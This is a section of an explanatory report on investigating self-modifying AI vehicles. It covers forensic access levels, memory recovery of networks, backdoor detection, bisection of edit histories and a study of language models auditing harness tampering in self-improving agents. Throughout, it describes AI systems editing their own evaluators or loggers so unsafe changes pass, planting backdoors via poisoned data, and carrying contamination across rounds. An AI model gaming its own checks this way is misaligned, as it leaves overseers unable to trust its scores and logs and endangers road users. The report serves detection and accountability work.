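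The Fiat device was a timer that controlled when the exhaust catalyst, which traps nitrogen oxides, could be purged. The firmware had one purging schedule labelled "homologation", meaning official approval, and another labelled "real driving". The first could start a purge only within 1,600 seconds of the engine starting, which is about as long as a standard test. A week before a German environmental group accused the 500X of exceeding emissions limits, the car's manufacturer had said its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. It had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study appeared. Strictly speaking, a timer doesn't detect anything, so the company and the researchers could agree on what the code did but disagree on what to call it. The best evidence of purpose is the labels, which came from the documentation. Code that a program wrote for itself might have no such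 documentation, or its comments might be as misleading as version 114's comment beside its deleted markers.

### The crash data that Tesla could not find

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. The driver was looking for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator.

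According to evidence in the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the car had collected video and other data from the crash in one file, sent the file to Tesla's servers within minutes and deleted its own copy. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find this data. In 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla then located the file on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence, while its lawyers said it had made a mistake.

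The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what Autopilot had detected before the impact. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict and said the driver alone was at fault.

The manufacturer had the evidence almost immediately, but the people suing it needed about five years to get it. They succeeded because a deleted file's contents usually stay in storage until something overwrites them, and a wrecked car writes little new data. A self-modifying vehicle that still ran after a crash, or stayed powered in a storage yard, might overwrite the evidence as it tested and saved new versions of its code. Investigators would first need to stop it from editing itself, preferably without cutting power to its memory.

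### What an investigator can reach

No single party in these cases had everything. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that access matters more than the type of system, because it limits what an investigator can collect, preserve and conclude. They distinguish three levels:

- White-box access covers the inside of the model: its weights, its training data and the process that produced it. The developer usually has this.
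- Grey-box access covers the deployed system, including logs, instructions, stored data and settings, but not the weights or training data. A company that uses someone else's model is typically in this position.
- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. An outside regulator often begins here.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that these levels are simplifications, and the vehicle cases fit them loosely. The diesel researchers had compiled firmware and leaked documents but no source code. The Benavides plaintiffs started with little more than a wreck and police records, and moved up a level when the hacker read the car's memory.

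A hypothetical case in the paper shows how investigators' access affects their conclusions. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer concludes with high confidence that poisoned training examples caused this. The firm uses its logs to rule out some causes and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but not why, and by then the developer has updated the model. The regulator has no model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this a tool the field lacks.

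The need is greater for a car that edits its own code, because it could change versions during a trip. The attestation would have to come from code that the car cannot edit.

### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with the contents of the processor and working memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar nine-layer order for AI systems. The right-hand column below gives this report's own rough equivalent of each layer for a self-modifying vehicle.

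| Layer, most short-lived first | Possible counterpart in the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the AI chip | The network's calculations at the moment of impact |
| 2. The full input assembled for the model | The sensor data behind one decision, or the instructions that led a language model to write an edit |
| 3. Data in transit | Messages to the brakes, uploads to a server |
| 4. Working memory of the host computer | The running program, including changes never saved to storage |
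| 5. Operating logs | Trip records and the hard-brake log |
| 6. Stores of reference data | Maps and saved driving examples |
| 7. Records of the system's actions, and its memory | Proposed, accepted and rejected edits |
| 8. Weights and saved training stages | The driving network after each round of training |
| 9. Training data and the history of the model | The original training data, the lineage and the test results that selected each edit |

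The first three layers are usually lost unless someone arranged to record them before the incident. The last two are stable, but usually only the developer holds them. The evidence that best explains an incident is therefore often the hardest for those first affected to obtain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the volatility-reachability inversion, and the Tesla case fits it closely.

A self-modifying vehicle could change this order. The list has no separate layer for the program's own code, presumably because developers normally keep it safely in a repository. In the delivery vehicle the code changes with every edit, so an old version could be lost sooner than an ordinary log. The weights would also move up the list if the vehicle retrained its network between shifts. The lineage, listed as the most stable evidence, might exist only in the car. The manufacturer would then have no copy,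 and an owner or insurer could destroy the best evidence by scrapping the wreck.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their process as a first scaffold and have not tested it on a collection of real investigations. The order is still useful before such a vehicle goes on the road, because someone can go through it layer by layer and ask whether the vehicle saves each layer, where, and whether the vehicle's own code can delete it.

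### Records from each stage of a system's life

A second framework sorts evidence by where it originates. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an AI system into seven stages and lists the artefacts (traces that could serve as evidence) that each stage leaves.

| Stage | Examples of artefacts |
|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | Policies, design documents, test and audit results, version history |
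| Data acquisition | Raw data, access logs, payments |
| Data preparation | Cleaned data, processing scripts |
| Model development | Weights, saved training stages, training settings |
| Model integration | The code around the model |
| Deployment | Packaged software, settings, delivery scripts |
| Use | Sensor inputs, outputs, logs |

Staeves and colleagues also judged whether investigators can already obtain and analyse these artefacts. Established techniques are enough to find out when abnormal behaviour first occurred, because the evidence consists of test results, audits, user feedback, backups and version history. Investigators can also obtain evidence of how a changed training setting affected a model, but they need new techniques to analyse it. Because training still consists largely of trying many settings and keeping what works, Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators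 can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property on purpose. They advise investigators to start with the ordinary documents and often to examine the model itself only as a last resort.

They tested the framework on one real case, the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They identified 30 artefacts relating to the automated system in the 44 items of the US National Transportation Safety Board's public file. All but a few belong to the first stage. These include rules on fatigue and mobile phones, operator training, the procedures for switching the system on and off, and two audits after the crash. The others are records of use, such as sensor measurements and a table of how the system classified the pedestrian from moment to moment. The list contains no weights, training data or saved training stages. The investigators could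 still assess the responsibility of both the developer and the person in the driver's seat, because much of it depended on how people had set up and supervised the testing.

This advice would work less well for a self-modifying vehicle. Edits that the vehicle made and approved itself would have no design document, meeting or signature behind them. The vehicle would also repeat the later stages itself, possibly every night, as it gathered data, retrained, changed the surrounding code and deployed the result. The ordinary documents might still show who let the vehicle edit its evaluator, but to explain edit 47, the investigator would need the artefacts that Staeves and colleagues rank as hardest to analyse.

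The single case study in *FALC* can show that the framework is usable, but not that its list is complete. *FALC* also leaves out the end of a system's life, when someone deletes data or destroys backups, on the grounds that this mainly raises questions about hiding evidence. But a self-modifying vehicle may delete old versions simply to save space, so deletion would be part of its normal use.

### Examining a suspect system

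An investigator may have the vehicle but no history of it. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, consider how to tell from a system's behaviour whether someone has tampered with it. Their case study is a fictional drone that drops a parcel when its image recogniser detects a landing site. An attacker retrains the recogniser so that the drone drops parcels on a victim, and may later restore the original version to hide the attack.

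The researchers trained image recognisers on a public set of small pictures, with one category standing for "drop the parcel". They compared three groups of 30 networks. The first was untouched. In the second, the attacker's pictures replaced the legitimate pictures that should trigger the drop. In the third, the attacker's pictures were added to the legitimate ones.

| Network | Error over all categories | Error on legitimate triggers | Attacker-type pictures that fail to trigger the drop |
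|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 44% | 40% | 99% |
| Attacker's pictures replace the originals | 44% | 99% | 40% |
| Attacker's pictures added to the originals | 44% | 42% | 43% |

An overall test detects neither kind of tampering. Testing each category separately reveals the replacement, because the drone no longer does its proper job, but not the addition, which leaves that job intact. The last column reveals both, but to compute it an investigator must already suspect what the attacker's pictures show. Similarly, if an edit added a rare special case to a vehicle's driving, the vehicle would pass its standard tests, and the investigator would have to guess the circumstances in which it behaves differently.

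Schneider and Breitinger suggest trying many groups of unlabelled pictures and ranking the categories by how often the network assigns each group to them. For pictures like the attacker's, the suspicious category had a median rank of 4 out of 97, compared with 12 for unrelated pictures. This narrows the search, though the ranks varied widely. With some access to the network's internal signals, investigators could also look for features that are linked to the drop but absent from legitimate pictures. Pictures like the attacker's shared almost no features with the legitimate triggers, but neither did unrelated pictures, so this second test is useful only after the ranking has eliminated the unrelated ones.

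The networks were wrong 44 per cent of the time, far too often for any vehicle, and Schneider and Breitinger acknowledge this weakness. Their open questions include how to investigate systems based on reinforcement learning and how to detect that someone has reset a system. A reset can also happen without an attacker, because a learner that uses Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm undoes its own changes.

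### Recovering a model from memory

If each vehicle's network keeps learning on the road, the manufacturer's copy is out of date and the investigator needs the one in the car. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that recovers a network from snapshots of a computer's memory. Recovery is difficult because the weights usually sit in the graphics processor's memory as one long run of numbers, with nothing to mark where each layer begins. The description of the layers is in main memory, among many leftover objects.

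The tool first searches the main memory for the object that represents the whole network. It follows that object's links to each layer and records the name and shape of every block of numbers it should find. It then looks for matching blocks, discards damaged or outdated ones, and reads the weights from whichever memory holds them. Finally, it loads the reassembled network into a new process on the investigator's computer. In tests with two widely used software frameworks, it recovered all 30 networks exactly, the largest of which had about 94 million weights.

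Oygenblik and colleagues illustrate its use with a simulated crash. A self-driving car has learned from new images since it left the factory, and an attacker has added doctored pictures of traffic signs to those images. These pictures carry a small mark, and the network learns to read any sign with that mark as a speed limit sign. One investigator can only feed the network inputs and watch its outputs, while another recovers the network from the car's memory and examines its weights.

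The first investigator's method missed the hidden behaviour in every experiment, in runs of 41 to 58 hours. The second investigator's method detected it in every poisoned network in about an hour and a half, plus up to six hours for the recovery. The second method also raised four false alarms, but the researchers could recognise them because the genuine signal was much stronger. These results are good evidence that access to the weights helps, at least for this type of attack and these two methods.

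Finding a hidden behaviour in a vehicle's network is weaker evidence about what caused the crash. Some hidden behaviours worked almost every time, but others hardly worked. In one network, a mark on a sign changed how the network read it in only 1.3 per cent of cases. An investigator who found that behaviour would still have to show that a marked sign stood at the scene and that the network had misread it. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest checking photographs of the road for this purpose.

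The method also needs a snapshot taken while the memory still has power, which a collision may cut. Even a perfect snapshot contains only one version of the network. An investigator could compare it with the network that left the factory to measure the total change, but could not determine the order of the changes or the reasons for them. After edit 64, a snapshot of the delivery vehicle would show the raised logger threshold and the shorter following distance, but not which came first.

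Memory recovery is less complete for the code surrounding the network. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, in *Achieving Zen*, criticise earlier techniques for ignoring the program that a network needs in order to run. The manufacturer of an ordinary car could supply that program, but if the car modifies its own code, the investigator also has to find it.

### What the rules require in late 2026

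None of the main rules on vehicle records appears to require a manufacturer to keep the code from every edit. They were written for cars whose software comes from the manufacturer in numbered releases.

UN Regulation 160 requires event data recorders to save measurements such as speed and braking for about five seconds before an impact. For the delivery vehicle, such a recorder might show how hard the car braked just before the impact, but it would not show which version of the code had set the following distance. If the recorder is a separate device, its data would not depend on the edited logger.

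Automated cars also need a data storage system for automated driving. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the system records when the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The software version present at each event must be identifiable. This requirement comes closest to the attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun want, but it depends on each version having a meaningful name, and a version the car wrote itself might not have one. Storage is also limited, so new entries eventually replace the oldest.

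UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to run a management system that assesses and documents each software update before release, and to keep a register of the software versions relevant to a vehicle's approval. The register includes integrity validation data, such as a checksum, which is a short code computed from the software that changes if any part of the software does. The regulation counts a change of configuration parameters as an update, so it would cover a constant like the ones that switched on the diesel devices. On a plain reading, an edit to the delivery vehicle's following distance would need an entry too. But a checksum can only confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, so if the vehicle has overwritten version 46, nobody can rebuild it from the register's checksum. And since the manufacturer must assess each update before release, it is hard to see how a vehicle that approved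 its own edits could comply.

The drafts of the UN forum's new global rules on automated driving relied partly on the manufacturer's safety case. A regulator could reject the safety case for a self-modifying vehicle that kept no edit history, but that would be a judgement on one manufacturer's argument and would not create a general duty to keep every edit.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on logging. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain, it requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lives, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned, and regulates how long providers keep the logs. But the Act leaves cars that need type approval largely to vehicle law, so these requirements don't apply to them directly. The requirements also concern events, so a detailed log of everything the vehicle did could meet such a requirement without containing the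 code that controlled it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from software within the manufacturer's control. A company would therefore have a poor defence in arguing that the car changed itself if it had designed the car to do so and could have stopped it.

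The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A claimant in a dispute like the one over the Tesla file could use this rule, since the company had the file. But the duty covers only evidence at the company's disposal, and a manufacturer whose vehicles overwrite their old versions may truthfully have nothing to disclose. The claimant could then turn to another provision, which lets the court presume a defect or a causal link if it seems likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer has to rebut that presumption, which might be hard without a history of the vehicle's edits. This gives companies a financial reason to keep the edits, though a company could still decide that losing an occasional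 case costs less than the storage.

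## Audits that trace behaviour to an edit in the code history

If the delivery vehicle's manufacturer had kept all 64 edits, an auditor could look for the one that made the vehicle follow so closely. Programmers have long done a simpler version of this task when an update breaks a working program, and their methods carry over quite well. But the measured results come from ordinary programs and software agents, and nobody seems to have published such an audit of a vehicle.

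### Rebuilding the version that crashed

The auditor starts by recovering the original program and applying the edits in order, which gives versions 1 to 64. This requires a store that never overwrites old code. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes one for coding agents. When the agent replaces a piece of code, the database keeps the old piece and records the round in which it was retired. To rebuild the program as it stood after round 19, an auditor selects every piece the agent had written by then and not yet retired.

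The database also links each change to the failed test that prompted it and to the language model's explanation. The failure text is better evidence than the explanation because it comes straight from the testing tool, while the explanation is the model's own account of its change. The databases took up little storage, typically 52 to 68 kilobytes for a small programming task.

Next, the auditor checks that the recovered versions are genuine. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to make it impractical to create a different file that matches it. If the vehicle stored a hash of version 46 when it created it, the auditor can compute the hash of the recovered file and compare it with the stored one.

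Hashes can also protect the order of the edits. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, describe a log of coding agents' work in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry 19 = SHA-256(hash of entry 18, entry 19)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Altering entry 19 later would change its hash and every hash after it. The prototype checks about 126,000 entries a second, so checking the delivery vehicle's history would take no noticeable time. But a program that could rewrite the whole log could also recompute every hash, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash.

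The auditor then rebuilds the environment in which the code ran, including the weights in use that day, the libraries, the settings and the compiler that built the program. The settings can matter as much as the code, since changing constants was enough to switch on the diesel cars' defeat devices.

The auditor can now replay the incident in two ways. The first is to feed the recorded sensor data to version 64 and compare its commands with those in the log. If they match, the auditor probably has the right version, and if not, something is missing or wrong. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a similar check for software agents, called strict replay, which compares a rerun with the log event by event and stops at the first difference. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the system stores every answer and reuses it during replay.

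Recorded data can't show how a different version would have driven. An older version would have braked earlier, and from that moment the recording would show the van at the wrong distance. The auditor therefore needs a simulator that recreates the scene and responds to what the vehicle does. Any conclusion drawn from it depends on how well the simulated van, road and brakes match the real ones.

### Finding each edit in six tests

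The auditor can find the faulty edit with six replays of the crash, rather than one for each of the 64 versions, by using a method called bisection. The version-control program Git has a command for it. The user names a version that works and a later one that doesn't, then tests a version about halfway between them. If that version works, the fault came in later; otherwise it was already there. Each test halves the number of suspect edits, from 64 to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A history of a thousand edits would need about ten tests.

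The property can be something other than a fault. Git's manual, for example, labels versions "fast" and "slow" to find the change that slowed a program down. So the auditor of the delivery vehicle can run a second search, testing each version on the same simulated shift and comparing the score it records with the score from the original logger.

| Test | Version tried in the first search | Does it crash? | Version tried in the second search | Do the two scores differ? |
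|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | No | 32 | Yes |
| 2 | 48 | Yes | 16 | No |
| 3 | 40 | No | 24 | Yes |
| 4 | 44 | No | 20 | Yes |
| 5 | 46 | No | 18 | No |
| 6 | 47 | Yes | 19 | Yes |

The first search finds edit 47 and the second finds edit 19. An auditor who asked only about the crash would have missed edit 19, because the vehicle drives identically under versions 18 and 19.

Bisection is reliable only if the property switches once and stays switched. Suppose edit 30 had shortened the following distance, edit 35 had restored it, and edit 47 had shortened it again. Version 32 would crash in the first test, so the search would move to the earlier half of the history and end at edit 30, whose effect had disappeared 29 edits before the real crash. A system that undoes its own changes, as Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm does, could easily produce a history like this. Testing every version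 would reveal the problem but require ten times as many tests.

Each test must also be reliable. If a close-following version crashed in 60 per cent of replays, because the simulated traffic varied, a single replay would wrongly clear it 40 per cent of the time. The first search tests two such versions, 48 and 47, and with one replay of each it would have a 36 per cent chance of getting both right. If version 48 were wrongly cleared and every later replay crashed, the search would wrongly identify edit 49 as the cause. With five replays of each version, the chance of wrongly clearing each one falls to about 1 per cent.

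Missing versions also make the result less precise. Without version 46, an auditor testing whole versions could narrow the search to edits 46 and 47 but could not tell which one was responsible.

### Searching through combinations of edits

Delta debugging, a method from the computer scientist Andreas Zeller, tries edits in different combinations, whereas bisection keeps them in their original order. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, starts with the debugging tool GDB, which stopped working properly for one user after an upgrade that changed 178,000 lines. Zeller's prototype found the single change responsible within a few hours.

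*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* sets out the algorithm. It needs a working program and a set of changes that together make it fail:

1. Split the changes into two groups and apply each group on its own.
2. If one group alone causes the failure, discard the other changes and start again with that group.
3. Otherwise, leave out one group at a time. If the program still fails without a group, discard that group.
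4. If neither step removes anything, split the changes into twice as many groups and repeat. Stop when each group is a single change and the failure needs all of them.

According to *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025), delta debugging relies on three assumptions. Monotonicity means adding changes to a failing combination never makes it pass. Unambiguity means the failure comes from one particular set of changes, not from either of two separate sets. Consistency means every combination gives a clear result.

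Edits to a real program often break the last assumption. If edit 50 alters a function that edit 33 created, applying edit 50 alone gives a program that won't run. If edit 52 had weakened the emergency braking enough to cause the crash without edit 47, the method would report only one of the two, and the vehicle would still crash after an engineer undid that edit. When the assumptions fail, the algorithm can still find a set of edits that no longer causes the failure if any single edit is removed, but a smaller set that causes it may exist.

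For the delivery vehicle, the edits the method returns depend on what the auditor tests. If the auditor applies edits directly to the original program and replays the crash, the method returns only edit 47, because that edit shortens the following distance whatever the logger does. The auditor could instead offer the edits, in order, to the vehicle's own acceptance rule and check whether the vehicle ends up following closely. When edit 47 is offered alone, the rule rejects it because it scores 50 against the original's 80. The rule accepts edit 19 alone, but that edit doesn't change the driving. The vehicle ends up following closely only when both edits are offered, so the method returns both.

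### Two senses of cause

The two tests give different answers because "cause" has two meanings. Edit 47 is a cause in the running program, since removing it from version 64 makes the vehicle keep its distance. Zeller uses this sense in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, which narrows down the variables behind a failure by altering a run and checking whether the outcome changes. Edit 19 is a cause in the code's history, because the evaluator would have rejected edit 47 if edit 19 had never been made, even though removing edit 19 from version 64 doesn't stop the close following.

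An engineer who wants to make the other vehicles safe tonight needs the first sense and should undo edit 47, but should also undo edit 19, which altered the logger. If only edit 47 were undone, the evaluator would still accept edits that trade hard braking for distance. Undoing only edit 19 would correct the incentive but leave the vehicle dangerous for the time being. With the original logger back, version 64 would score about 50, so the evaluator would accept any proposal to restore the old following distance, which scores 80.

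Claims about what would have happened otherwise are harder to prove. The auditor can recompute both scores, so it is nearly certain that the original logger would have rejected edit 47. But the vehicle might still have crashed, because after the rejection the system might have proposed a slightly shorter distance that passed, or another way of weakening the logger.

An auditor could investigate this by forking, another feature of Nakajima's system. A fork copies the log up to a chosen event, changes something and lets the run continue from there. Replaying the copied part takes almost no computation because the system reuses the stored answers. The auditor could fork the delivery vehicle's history just before edit 19, block that edit and see what the vehicle became. After the fork, the language model that writes the edits would give new answers, which could differ from run to run, so a single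 fork would prove little. Running a hundred forks might show how often close following appeared without edit 19, provided the auditor could still run the same model. Nakajima says the design makes this possible but does not test it on a self-improving agent.

### Asking language models to find tampering

The second bisection succeeded because the auditor thought to compare the two scores. An auditor with no particular suspicion would have to read the edits, or have a language model read them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* measures how well language models do this. The harness is the code around a language model that runs it, gives it tools and scores its work. The study's definition of tampering is broader than reward tampering, because it covers any edit that breaks one of seven obligations, whatever the model intended and whether or not the score rose.

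| Obligation | What must be true | Invented example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion based on it | Edit 19 raises the hard-brake threshold |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The log shows 0 hard brakes when the logger counted 4 |
| Procedural integrity | A decision follows its set procedure | The evaluator accepts a candidate after half a test shift |
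| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | A candidate reads the secret test route |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files keep their contents | An edit changes the sealed copy of the logger |
| Provenance | Each item carries its true source and version | Version 46's score appears under version 47 |
| Completeness | No required item is missing | An edit drops rush-hour shifts from the test |

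The study also classifies an edit by what the changed code does: running a version, evaluating it, selecting versions to keep, recording results, or passing material on to later rounds. It gives the example of a two-line edit that replaces the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before saving it, which is a failure of fidelity in recording. Edit 19 would be a failure of measurement validity in evaluation. Edit 47 breaks no obligation, so even a perfect audit for tampering would not flag it.

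Nobody has reliable labels for the edits that self-improving agents make in practice, so the researchers planted edits whose labels they knew. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow (a system that searches for better workflows). OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol then added one to five pairs of edits to each change. In each pair, one edit tampers with the harness, and the other goes in the same place and serves the same apparent purpose without tampering. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor can't pick out the tampering by its style.

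In one test, the auditing model judged a marked passage. In the other, it had to find the tampered lines in the whole change. The table gives results for five of the models as percentages.

| Auditor | Marked passages judged correctly | Job of the code named correctly | Obligation named correctly | Planted tampering found | Honest planted edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 84.2 | 9.4 |
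| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 46.8 | 52.3 | 86.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6 | 45.1 | 52.3 | 74.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 83.4 | 81.2 |

(The columns on naming come from the test with marked passages, and count a missed edit as wrong.)

The best models are good at detecting that something is wrong, but they identify the fault correctly only about half the time. This may be partly because the categories overlap. For example, someone could reasonably file edit 19 under fidelity, since the log shows no hard brakes when there were four. Still, an investigator has to explain to a court or a regulator what an edit did, and a person would have to check that explanation. The trained Qwen model finds most of the tampering mainly because it flags nearly everything.

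The planted edits are also limited to the kinds Sol could write. The researchers gave Sol real examples to work from, but unfamiliar kinds of tampering might be harder to spot than these figures indicate.

### Testing the reported rates

The researchers then used Luna to audit the published runs of five systems. Luna finds less tampering than Sol, but it cost about a thirtieth as much in the test of finding tampered lines. It reported tampering in all five systems, from 18.3 per cent of rounds for AFlow to 84.6 per cent for ADAS, a system that designs agents.

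These rates need care because Luna's known error rates are per edit, while the reported rates are per round, and a round can contain many edits. If each round contained just one edit, a standard correction would subtract the false alarms and allow for the misses:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.063) ÷ (0.749 − 0.063)

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this gives 83 per cent instead of the reported 63.1. For ADAS it gives 114 per cent, which is impossible. So either the rounds contained several edits that Luna could flag, or Luna behaves differently on real edits.

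If the rounds contained several edits, each round was more likely to include a false alarm. With k honest edits in a round, each with an independent 6.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.937ᵏ, or 48 per cent for ten edits. The last column below shows how many honest edits per round would produce the whole reported rate without tampering.

| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Honest edits per round that would give the same rate |
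|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

The study notes that real changes often contain many edits across several files, so numbers like these are not absurd. The planted honest edits probably look more suspicious than most real ones because Sol wrote them as counterparts to tampering, so Luna may raise false alarms on fewer than 6.3 per cent of ordinary edits. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would raise the estimate of the true rates.

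The real edits have no verified labels, although the researchers checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand. The rates are therefore based on what one model flagged as suspected tampering, not on confirmed cases. Some tampering quite plausibly occurred in these runs, especially as the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers documented a case. The ranking of the systems is less certain, because a system that makes more edits per round would look worse even if none of them involved tampering.

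Estimates of how long tampering lasts need the same caution. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, some dating from the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100. A false alarm in round 5 would be counted again in every descendant, so repeated false alarms may explain part of this accumulation. The general pattern still makes sense, because selection by score doesn't weed out tampering that leaves the score high. This analysis isn't possible for ADAS, because its published files don't record which version came from which.

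Luna's error rates suggest using it to shortlist the delivery vehicle's edits for closer study. If edit 19 were the only tampering among the 64, Luna would have about a 75 per cent chance of flagging it, and would also flag about four of the 63 honest edits. The auditor could then test each flagged edit by comparing recorded scores with the original logger's. This would take less work than studying all 64, but the auditor would miss edit 19 if Luna did not flag it.

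### When an edit came from another vehicle

The discussion so far assumes that each vehicle writes all its own edits. But a fleet might let its vehicles copy successful edits from one another. If the crashed vehicle copied the unsafe edit, the behaviour began in another vehicle, before the crashed vehicle's first unsafe version.

Yu and Cui (2026), in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, study this problem with groups of three to seven coding agents. The agents rewrite a function that determines how to handle requests, and sometimes adopt each other's versions. Yu and Cui planted an unsafe change that let one kind of request skip the usual confirmation. The method has to identify the agent and version where the behaviour started, or report that it arose locally, using the agents' code archives and timestamps but no record of what the agents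 copied from each other.

The method works backwards:

1. It finds the first unsafe version of the agent under investigation.
2. It picks the three other agents whose code for that function looks most similar. From each it takes up to two versions, the first unsafe one and the most similar one.
3. It inserts each candidate's function into the first unsafe version and runs the result on 16 ordinary requests, 7 malformed ones and the request that revealed the fault. It keeps a candidate only if every response matches.
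4. It chooses the earliest match in nearly all cases, goes to that agent's first unsafe version, and repeats the search from there until it finds no earlier source.

Two agents can develop the same fault independently, but if they also handle ordinary requests identically, copying becomes a more likely explanation.

The method found the exact origin in 96.8 per cent of 158 queries. Comparing behaviour against every archived version without repeating the search found it in only 77.2 per cent, because the comparison often stopped at an agent that had merely passed the code on. Text similarity found it in 20.9 per cent. Bisecting each agent's history and blaming the earliest unsafe agent found it in 42.4 per cent. Checking every version for the fault gave the same result, so missed reversals can't explain most of bisection's errors. The larger problem is that the earliest agent with a fault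 may have no connection to the one under investigation.

Yu and Cui refined the method on the same histories that supplied the 158 queries, so the results on those queries could overstate its accuracy. But in newly generated histories, it got all 34 queries right, compared with 22 for the simpler matching. On a small set of different faults, it got 9 of 11 right. Both errors arose after an agent in the middle of the chain had revised its code and come to behave like an unrelated agent.

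The most important result for an investigator is that the method usually blames the wrong agent when the true source's archive is missing. The researchers deleted that archive in each of the 135 queries that had an outside source. The method then blamed another agent in 128 of them and reported a local origin in the other 7. It could not recognise that the true source was missing. If the vehicle that first wrote edit 47 had been scrapped, the method would probably name some other vehicle, and the match would look just as convincing.

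### What no checker can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no auditing tool can correctly determine, for every possible version of the code, whether it can ever behave dangerously. If some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program ever commands a dangerously short following distance. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P that has nothing to do with driving ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, commands the short distance, and then run the checker on the new program. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

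The theorem rules out only a single method that is right about all programs, and an auditor has just 65 particular versions to check, counting the original. The auditor can still try to prove things about one of them, or use a tool that sometimes returns "don't know". The theorem doesn't apply to questions about the text of the code, such as whether edit 19 changed the threshold. The auditor can also run version 47 for ten simulated minutes and see whether it crashes.

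Exact answers are possible for some self-modifying code if the changes follow strict rules. Touili and Ye (2019), in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code*, model a program that can replace some of its rules with others from a fixed, finite list. They give algorithms that compute every situation such a program can reach, and they used them to detect malicious software. The algorithms avoid the easier approach of translating the program into an ordinary one with a separate state for each possible set of active rules, because 40 rules allow about a trillion sets. A vehicle that could choose only among approved following distances might fit this model, but one whose language model writes new code would not, because nobody could list the rules in advance.

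### Clean source code and a dishonest compiler

Reading the source code also assumes that the running program matches it. In a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could make that assumption false. As Roesner and Kohno (2026) summarise the idea in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, someone alters a compiler so that it adds a hidden entrance to a particular program, and also adds both alterations whenever it compiles a new compiler. The hidden entrance then keeps coming back even if the source code of both programs is clean. Roesner and Kohno show that self-modifying coding agents can suffer comparable contamination, which often persists through later rounds of improvement on clean material.

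The tools that build the vehicle's software are also evidence. The auditor should hash the compiled program as well as the source, rebuild the program from source with an unrelated compiler, and compare how the two versions drive. If a language model wrote the edits, its exact version is evidence too, since undoing a harmful edit won't help much if the same model is likely to write it again. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't create themselves, but no investigator could apply that standard in practice. An independent rebuild at least makes tampering harder to hide, because both toolchains would have to insert the same change.

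### Logs outside the vehicle's reach

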